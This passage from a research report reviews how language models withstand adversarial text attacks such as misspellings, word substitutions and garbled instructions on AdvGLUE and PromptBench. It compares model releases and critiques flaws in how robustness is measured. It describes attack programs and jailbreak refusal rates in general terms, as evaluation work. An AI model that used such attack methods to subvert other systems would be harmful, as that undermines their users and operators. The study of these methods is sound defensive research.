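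If that were the whole explanation, the advantage should disappear on other tasks. The next table shows the published drop rates, averaged separately over PromptBench's eight GLUE tasks and its five other tasks. Clean accuracy is the average over the five GLUE tasks that AdvGLUE uses.

| Model | Clean accuracy, % | Drop rate, eight GLUE tasks | Drop rate, five other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2, 20 billion parameters | 90.9 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
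| Flan-T5-large, 0.8 billion | 86.4 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ChatGPT | 81.9 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Llama 2 chat, 13 billion | 46.7 | 0.54 | – |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | 23.2 | 0.72 | – |

Flan-UL2 lost twice as much performance on tasks outside GLUE as on GLUE tasks, which suggests that its robustness comes partly from training on GLUE. But it still lost less than ChatGPT on the other tasks, and Flan-T5-large lost about the same share on both sets of tasks. The comparison is imperfect because Flan's training collection probably included some of the tasks outside GLUE.

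A model that has seen thousands of film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" may recognise the task from the sample and need little help from the instruction. This would protect it against a garbled instruction but not a garbled review. The February 2023 study of ChatGPT fits this explanation. Flan-T5-large got 59.5 per cent of AdvGLUE's altered reviews right, against 94.8 per cent of the clean reviews in Zhu and colleagues' test. ChatGPT's loss was about as large in the same rough comparison. Flan-T5's resistance to altered instructions does not seem to have carried over to altered samples.

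Gupta and colleagues' results on contrast sets support the same conclusion. A contrast set is a group of nearly identical examples, some with different correct labels, and a model gets credit only if it answers every one correctly. Flan-T5-11B scored much higher on the original examples than on whole groups, even for tasks in its training data. It was still more consistent on average than Llama 2 and Tülu 2.

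Instruction tuning also covers more than one method. Vicuna, which was tuned on users' conversations, got only 21 per cent of clean film reviews right, while Llama 2 chat of the same size got 90 per cent. Dolly, an instruction-tuned model with 6 billion parameters, got 0.5 per cent of the clean question pairs right.

### Newer releases

Liu and colleagues compared successive releases of the same models and found no steady improvement. The table gives the drop rates they reported for GPT-4 and GPT-4o with no solved examples in the prompt, averaged over the five tasks. The last column gives clean accuracy on MNLI with three examples.

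| Release | Loss, altered instruction | Loss, altered samples | Clean MNLI accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 85.9 |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 0.02 | 0.12 | – |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 0.02 | 0.10 | – |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 0.03 | 0.10 | – |

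GPT-4's April 2024 release scored 17 points lower on clean MNLI than the release before it and lost about twice as large a share of its score to altered samples. Altered instructions hardly changed the MNLI results. The four releases scored 87.7, 82.7, 85.0 and 65.2 per cent with them, so the last release's problem on MNLI was mostly lower accuracy rather than weaker resistance to altered instructions.

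GPT-4o's drop rate on altered samples fell only slightly across releases, mainly because of RTE, and the November 2024 release was less accurate than the earlier ones on many tasks. With an altered instruction on QNLI, for example, accuracy went from 88.9 to 88.1 and then 83.0 per cent over successive releases. Liu and colleagues conclude that the updates brought no improvement on these tests, which is fair for accuracy.

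Users can also get a different model without choosing to. From late January 2024, Liu and colleagues repeated their tests every week using the general names for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI can redirect to a new release. After OpenAI redirected the GPT-3.5 name to the January 2024 release in mid-February, that model's clean and robust scores fell on film reviews, MNLI and QNLI and rose on QQP. OpenAI made no such switch for GPT-4, whose scores hardly changed.

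Alibaba's Qwen models show a similar lack of progress. Without examples in the prompt, Qwen3 lost a larger share of its clean score than Qwen2.5 in 21 of 30 comparisons, which cover five tasks, two sizes and three combinations of altered instructions and samples. Six of those 21 are from RTE, which is unreliable here because of its long label. Without RTE, Qwen3 was worse in 15 of 24. The one-token limit may also have put Qwen3 at a disadvantage by preventing it from reasoning before it answered.

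Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training may be one reason for the setbacks. The November 2023 release of GPT-3.5 was their weakest classifier but also the best of the three at refusing harmful requests. It refused every plain harmful request, while the previous release refused 71 per cent. OpenAI announced new safety systems at about that time.

To test this idea, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 on about 20,000 safety examples. The model became much harder to jailbreak, or trick into answering harmful requests. Under one automated attack, its refusal rate rose from 16.9 to 86.3 per cent. The next table shows its accuracy on the five classification tasks, with no solved examples in the prompt.

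| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | SST-2 | MNLI | QQP | RTE | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety fine-tuning | 83.8 | 57.7 | 52.4 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| After safety fine-tuning | 52.2 | 38.3 | 38.2 | 17.2 | 16.8 |

After fine-tuning, the model scored close to chance on film reviews and MNLI. It seems to have largely lost the ability to do these tasks in this format, which is a different problem from being easy to attack. The format probably contributed, because the safety examples come from a project that trains models to reason about safety before they reply, while the classification test allows only a one-token answer. Scores on RTE and QNLI rose, but they started so far below chance that the rise probably reflects how the program reads labels.

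One such experiment, by Liu and colleagues, shows that narrow fine-tuning can damage a model's classification. It does not show that the safety content of the examples was the cause, because they did not fine-tune a second copy on 20,000 ordinary examples for comparison. It also does not show the effect of OpenAI's own training, which can mix safety examples with many other kinds of data.

### Reasoning before answering

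No study appears to have run AdvGLUE or PromptBench on the same model with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. In the closest test, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, with its reasoning setting at "none" and at "high". They put typing errors in one word in ten across four benchmarks covering reading comprehension, everyday reasoning and mathematics. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

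| Model | Clean | Wrong neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |

Turning on reasoning made no difference to GPT-5.4's accuracy on clean text, but it increased the accuracy lost to wrong-key typos from 9 points to almost 15. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-4o on these typos, although it was more accurate on clean text. The 6-point gap between the two settings is probably real, but this is not certain because the frontier models answered only about 100 questions per benchmark.

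Reasoning can also raise accuracy substantially and still leave a large drop under attack. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to work step by step on GSM8K, its accuracy on clean text rose from 42 to 90 per cent, then fell to 70 per cent when letters were swapped. The size of the drop alone would make the reasoning version look fragile, but a user would still much prefer its 70 per cent under attack to the 42 per cent GPT-4o scored on clean text without step-by-step work.

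This is partly because of which words the errors hit. In the same study, four smaller models that had solved a mathematics problem got it wrong 77 per cent of the time when the swapped characters were in a number, and 33 per cent otherwise. If "14" becomes "41", the text still contains a valid number, so careful reasoning leads to a wrong answer. A misspelt word is easier to work out from the words around it. Errors in an irrelevant sentence lowered these models' scores by only 2.5 points, compared with 21 points for the same kind of errors in relevant sentences.

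Some other tests also find no benefit from reasoning. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) tests models that carry out tasks with software tools while users or tools supply faulty information. Reasoning models had lower robustness scores than other models in most scenarios. The paper suggests that their training data is unusually clean, so they invent information to make sense of the errors. However, the two groups of models may also differ in other ways. *SyntaxBench* (2026) switches reasoning on and off within the same model, on tasks about the letters in a text, such as recognising palindromes. Reasoning hurt the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 and made almost no difference for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. These texts contain no attacks, but if reasoning doesn't help a model handle letters, it is unlikely to help it repair misspellings.

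Other studies suggest that reasoning can improve robustness. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested how well Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters could decide which of two answers was better. The models were more accurate and more robust with reasoning on than off, even when the non-reasoning versions received a scoring guide or a reference answer. Howe and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zaremba and others suggesting that more computation at answer time can reliably improve robustness. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes clear but uneven gains for reasoning models in a test of how well they follow their standing instructions.

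Whether reasoning before answering helps probably depends largely on what makes the task hard. It helps when the evidence is present but hard to combine, which may be why Grok 4.7 did well on ANLI. A short film review with its key word replaced leaves little to reason about, and DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons before it answers, did worst of the eight newer models on AdvGLUE's film reviews.

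## How much of the measured weakness comes from the measurement?

Faults in the measurement explain a large part of the largest losses and much less of the moderate ones. Automatic attacks probably change the correct answer for between a fifth and a third of the texts they alter. In PromptBench, leaving out the two models that could not do most of the tasks cuts the average loss from TextBugger's misspellings from 21 to 8 per cent. Some faults hide weakness instead. Raw scores include points a model could get by guessing, so GPT-4 lost only a fifth of its score on AdvGLUE's film reviews but almost half of its lead over guessing.

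### Altered texts whose correct answer changed

If an attack changes the correct answer, the scoring program marks a model wrong for reading the text properly, which makes the model look weaker than it is. Gupta and colleagues measured how often this happens. They ran five attack programs against their 19 fine-tuned models: TextFooler, TextBugger, DeepWordBug and two other word-level attacks, PWWS and BAE. The usual attack success rate counts every alteration that turns a correct answer into an error. Their corrected rate adds two conditions:

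corrected success rate = (1/|C|) Σ 1[model errs] × 1[detector passes the text] × 1[true label unchanged]

C is the set of samples that the model originally classified correctly, and each 1[...] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. GPT-4 decided whether the true label had changed. The detector was a BERT classifier that Gupta and colleagues trained to tell ordinary texts from altered ones.

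On MNLI, TextFooler's success rate against the 1.6-billion-parameter GPT2-XL fell from 94.9 to 6 per cent. DeepWordBug's success rate fell least of the five attacks on MNLI, but it still fooled the models on 51.5 per cent fewer examples than the usual rate implies. On AGNews, a dataset of news stories sorted by topic, it fooled them on 20.3 per cent fewer.

Changed labels explain less than half of the fall in TextFooler's success rate. For TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, about 40 per cent of the altered MNLI texts had a new label, averaged over the models. Subtracting that from TextFooler's 94.9 per cent would still leave about 55 per cent. The detector, which was trained on TextFooler's examples, must account for most of the rest. It wrongly flagged only 6.6 per cent of ordinary MNLI texts, so a company could use one to screen a classifier's inputs. But the chat models in the AdvGLUE studies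 had no such detector, so only the label correction applies to them.

The 40 per cent is probably too high, because GPT-4 makes mistakes as a judge, and when it mislabels a text whose label has not changed, the text counts as changed. One of the researchers labelled 100 altered texts for each of two attacks on each dataset. On MNLI, GPT-4 agreed with the researcher on 80 per cent of TextFooler's texts and 84 per cent of DeepWordBug's. If GPT-4 errs 10 to 20 per cent of the time and its mistakes are split evenly between the other two labels, the true figure would be 29 to 35 per cent.

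Other estimates are similar. When Wang, Xu and colleagues built AdvGLUE, crowd workers rejected 20 to 30 per cent of the examples they saw because the label had changed. The AdvGLUE paper also cites an earlier study by Zang and others in which as few as 65.5 per cent of altered texts kept a valid label. The AdvGLUE abstract puts the share of generated examples that change the meaning or mislead human annotators at around 90 per cent, but that figure includes examples that automatic filters removed before anyone had checked their labels.

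Some altered texts have no clear answer. The researcher who checked GPT-4's labels set aside 35 of TextFooler's 100 MNLI texts and 17 of DeepWordBug's as incomprehensible or ambiguous between two labels, but GPT-4 had to label them anyway. News stories were less affected, probably because a story's topic rarely depends on a single word. In that set, 12 of TextFooler's 100 stories and 4 of DeepWordBug's were impossible to label, and the share with a changed label ranged from 11 to 32 per cent.

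AdvGLUE's human check removed most of these faults. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between annotators corrected for chance, rose from 0.33 to 0.67 on MNLI and from 0.11 to 0.44 on QNLI. A few odd items remained. In one, a rewriting program turned a reviewer's bet that the video game is more fun than the film into a sentence starting "There exists a lot more fun than the film", and the official label is still "negative".

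The check also gives a human score to compare with the models. Wang, Xu and colleagues picked one worker's answer at random for each item and compared it with the majority label. The table compares the accuracy (%) of these answers with that of Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the newer models that Deniz and colleagues tested.

| | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
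| One crowd worker | 87 | 89 | 89 | 85 | 92 | 88.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.1 | 83.3 | 86.8 | 81.8 | 90.1 | 85.4 |

Gemini 3 Flash is only 2 to 6 points behind human accuracy on each task, so much of its remaining error may reflect items on which people also disagree. The comparison is loose because each worker's own vote counts towards the majority answer, and because the human scores leave out the distracting additions and human-written items, which are harder for models. The filter also kept only items on which at least four of five workers agreed, so a randomly chosen worker should match the majority at least 80 per cent of the time. Human accuracy of 85 per cent on QNLI implies that one of the five workers disagreed on about three quarters of the items.

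### Altered instructions that no longer describe the task

Zhu and colleagues answer the same objection to PromptBench by noting that their volunteers accepted most of the altered instructions. But the volunteers saw each one next to the original, which makes it easier to guess what a garbled version means. They accepted, for example, "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with", where the original had asked the model to resolve a question.

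Zhu and colleagues also reply that the losses barely changed without the kind of instruction that the volunteers had rejected. But five of the seven printed averages rise when these instructions are removed, which is strange because they were the worst ones. The printed averages for the full set are all lower than the plain mean of the 13 dataset rows above them, so this report's table adds that mean, calculated the same way before and after the removal. All figures are performance drop rates.

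| Attack | Printed average, all | Printed average, after removal | Mean of rows, all | Mean of rows, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| TextFooler | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| CheckList | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| StressTest | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Semantic | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

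By the consistent calculation, bad instructions account for about a seventh of the loss from the two word-level attacks and a fifth of the loss from the semantic attack. The effect is larger on some tasks. Without those instructions, TextFooler's loss on RTE falls from 0.37 to 0.26, and the semantic attack's loss on MNLI falls from 0.22 to 0.11. Most of the loss remains overall, so the reply largely holds, though it is weaker than the printed averages suggest.

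### Scores that start below chance

Drop rates become erratic when the clean score is low. Vicuna's drop rate on film reviews was 0.83, but it got only 21 per cent of the clean reviews right, with a standard deviation of 15 points across instructions. A model that scores this low is not doing the task, and the attack mostly measures how often it happens to produce a readable label.

The transfer tests show how unstable the ratio can be. When Zhu and colleagues gave Vicuna the BERT-ATTACK instructions they had found for Flan-T5-large, its average drop rate was −1.39, meaning its score more than doubled, with a standard deviation of 5.67.

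Zhu and colleagues excluded three models for poor clean scores, but they kept Vicuna, which scored slightly lower on film reviews than two of the excluded models, GPT-NeoX and Cerebras-GPT. They also kept Llama 2 chat, although its clean accuracy was below 50 per cent on five of the eight GLUE tasks. Without Vicuna and Llama 2, the average loss falls from the reported 0.21 to 0.08 for TextBugger, from 0.12 to 0.03 for CheckList's random strings, and from 0.31 to 0.21 for TextFooler. Typing errors then look like a minor problem, but word substitutions still reduce the score by a fifth.

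Low baselines explain only part of Llama 2's weakness. On film reviews, CoLA and MNLI, where it could do the task, it still lost 24, 38 and 32 per cent, compared with 17, 21 and 13 per cent for ChatGPT.

For a capable model, the same ratio makes losses look too small, because it gives credit for answers that guessing would get right. A better measure is the share of the model's lead over guessing that survives the attack:

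share of lead kept = (robust accuracy − chance) ÷ (clean accuracy − chance)

In *DecodingTrust*, GPT-4's accuracy on film reviews fell from 87.4 to 69.9 per cent under attack, a drop rate of 0.20. But its lead over guessing, which would score 50 per cent, fell from 37.4 points to 19.9, a loss of 47 per cent. Liu and colleagues, who also used the drop rate, warn that it cannot be the only measure because it depends on both the clean and the attacked score.

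### Answers that the program misreads

A scoring program can mark a correct judgement wrong because of how the model expressed it. On QNLI, Liu and colleagues found that Llama models gave answers that had the intended meaning but didn't exactly match the label. Length can also cause errors, because the label "not_entailment" is five tokens long. If the program requires the whole label but the model can write only one token, a model that judges every item correctly will get credit only when the answer is "entailment", and a model that leans towards "not_entailment" can score close to zero.

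This lowers both the clean and the attacked scores, so it can make the drop between them larger or smaller. It makes the absolute scores useless as a measure of ability. Release 1106 of GPT-3.5, which often ignored the required format, also gave different answers to the same question from run to run, even though Liu and colleagues had set the randomness of the output to zero. They therefore ran each test three times.

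Wang, Hu and colleagues sometimes read outputs by hand, which recovers answers that a program would miss but is hard for others to repeat. They also note that their comparison may be unfair to models that generate text, because a classifier such as DeBERTa can only output the allowed labels.

A model that gives every sample the same label causes the opposite error. Its accuracy does not drop when only the wording of the samples changes, so it looks perfectly robust. GPT-J and BLOOM probably did this in Wang, Hu and colleagues' study. Their scores match on AdvGLUE, ANLI and a set of product reviews, and differ only on a medical test with 50 possible diagnoses. Wang, Hu and colleagues do not mention constant answers, but publishing the share of each label in a model's output would show whether it gave them.

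### Too few items

The AdvGLUE development set has 576 items across five tasks, so chance has a large effect on single-task scores. ChatGPT got 20 of the 81 RTE items wrong, an error rate of 24.7 per cent. The 95 per cent interval, the range that would usually contain the true rate over many similar samples, follows from the standard formula:

24.7 ± 1.96 × √(24.7 × 75.3 ÷ 81) = 24.7 ± 9.4

The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 34 per cent. The next table gives the same calculation for every task in the February 2023 study.

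| Task | Items | ChatGPT's error rate, % | 95% interval | Next best model, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 148 | 39.9 | 32 to 48 | 40.5 |
| QQP | 78 | 18.0 | 9 to 26 | 28.2 |
| MNLI | 121 | 32.2 | 24 to 41 | 44.6 |
| QNLI | 148 | 34.5 | 27 to 42 | 38.5 |
| RTE | 81 | 24.7 | 15 to 34 | 34.6 |
| ANLI, round three | 1,200 | 55.3 | 52 to 58 | 57.7 |

Small samples make rankings unreliable, though they do not push the scores up or down. ChatGPT's lead on SST-2, QNLI and ANLI could easily be luck. On RTE, ChatGPT made eight fewer errors than text-davinci-003 on the same items. If the two models disagreed on only eight items, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, but if they disagreed on 20, it would arise about 11 per cent of the time. The published error rates do not show how many items they disagreed on.

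Five-task averages are less noisy than single-task scores. ChatGPT's average is 29.9 per cent, give or take about 3.7 points, so its 12-point lead over the next model is too large to be noise. Roughly the same margin applies to Deniz and colleagues' newer results on these items. The 1-point gap between GPT-4o and the first ChatGPT and the 2-point gap between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 are therefore too small to rank either pair.

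The PromptBench tests on ChatGPT and GPT-4 used 200 samples per GLUE task, which gives an accuracy of 80 per cent a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. Two design choices probably also exaggerate the loss. Zhu and colleagues attacked only the three best of the ten instructions of each type, and chance usually accounts for part of the best score on a small sample. The search then tries many altered versions of each instruction and keeps the most damaging, apparently using the same samples that produce the final score. Fresh samples would probably show a somewhat smaller drop, but these effects could not explain losses of 30 per cent.

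### Test items in the training data

GLUE, ANLI and the AdvGLUE development set are all public, so a model may have been trained on the items and their answers. Memorising the clean GLUE samples inflates a model's clean score, and the measured drop will be too large if the alterations prevent recall. Memorising the AdvGLUE items themselves makes a model look more robust than it is. Zhu and colleagues suggest that memorisation may also protect models against altered instructions.

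Wang, Hu and colleagues guarded against this risk in only one half of their study. Because they thought ChatGPT might have trained on all of GLUE, they tested it on unfamiliar kinds of text using only datasets published in 2022. For the adversarial half, they used AdvGLUE and ANLI, which were both published before 2022.

Some models have memorised public datasets. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) shows ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and the open model WizardCoder reproducing the first lines of the training data of CoNLL-2003, a dataset for recognising names in news text. People had uploaded that data to GitHub several times. The paper calls for researchers to measure contamination separately for each benchmark.

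It is less clear how much memorisation raises scores. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* compared GPT-3's score on each full benchmark with its score on only the items that showed no overlap with its training data. For a quarter of the benchmarks, more than half of the items potentially overlapped, yet in most cases the score barely changed. The paper concludes that either its method overestimated the overlap or contamination had little effect. That evidence dates from 2020, and newer models may have memorised more.

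Golchin and Surdeanu proposed a direct test in *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023). For an inference dataset, it works as follows:

1. The tester gives the model the first sentence of an item, names the dataset and the split (training or test), and asks for the second sentence exactly as it appears there.
2. The tester repeats the request without naming the dataset.
3. If naming the dataset brings the answer closer to the real sentence, the model has probably seen the item.

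This test would suit both benchmarks. Individual writers invented ANLI's hypotheses, so a model could hardly produce one verbatim by chance. The same is true of AdvGLUE's items, which contain peculiar errors such as "Hog Kong". No study appears to have published such a test for either benchmark.

A negative result on a contamination test would not show that a model is uncontaminated. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) reports a test that hid one of the four options in multiple-choice questions, asked models to supply it, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. Most scores were too low and too similar to show which models were contaminated. The paper also builds a modified benchmark in which each question's wrong options are the correct answers to other questions. A model that has only memorized which answers were correct should struggle with this version, because every option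 will look familiar.

Comparing scores on AdvGLUE's hidden test set and public development set is a simpler check for memorisation, because a model that had memorised the public items should score higher on them. GPT-4 did better on the hidden items and GPT-3.5 on the public ones, but these results are inconclusive because the studies used different instructions and, for GPT-3.5, different releases. Running one model with one instruction on both sets would be a much better test.

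### A protocol for a sound evaluation

A study that followed these steps would avoid most of the faults:

1. Test every model on the unaltered originals with the same instruction, and leave out any task on which the model does not clearly beat always giving the commonest label.
2. Have at least five people label each altered text without seeing the original, and publish the share of texts they reject. For an altered instruction, ask people to do the task from that instruction alone.
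3. Let the model write its full answer, fix the rules for reading it in advance, and report invalid answers and the share of each label separately.
4. Send the unaltered requests several times, so that ordinary variation between runs does not count as damage.
5. Search for damaging alterations on one set of samples and measure the loss on another.
6. Give all models the same items and publish the answer to each one, so that others can compare models item by item. If two models of about 75 per cent accuracy answer different items, each needs about 580 for a 5-point gap to reach the edge of the 95 per cent interval.
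7. Include items written after the models' training data ends, and compare scores on these with scores on the public ones.
8. Publish clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the share of the lead over guessing that the model kept.
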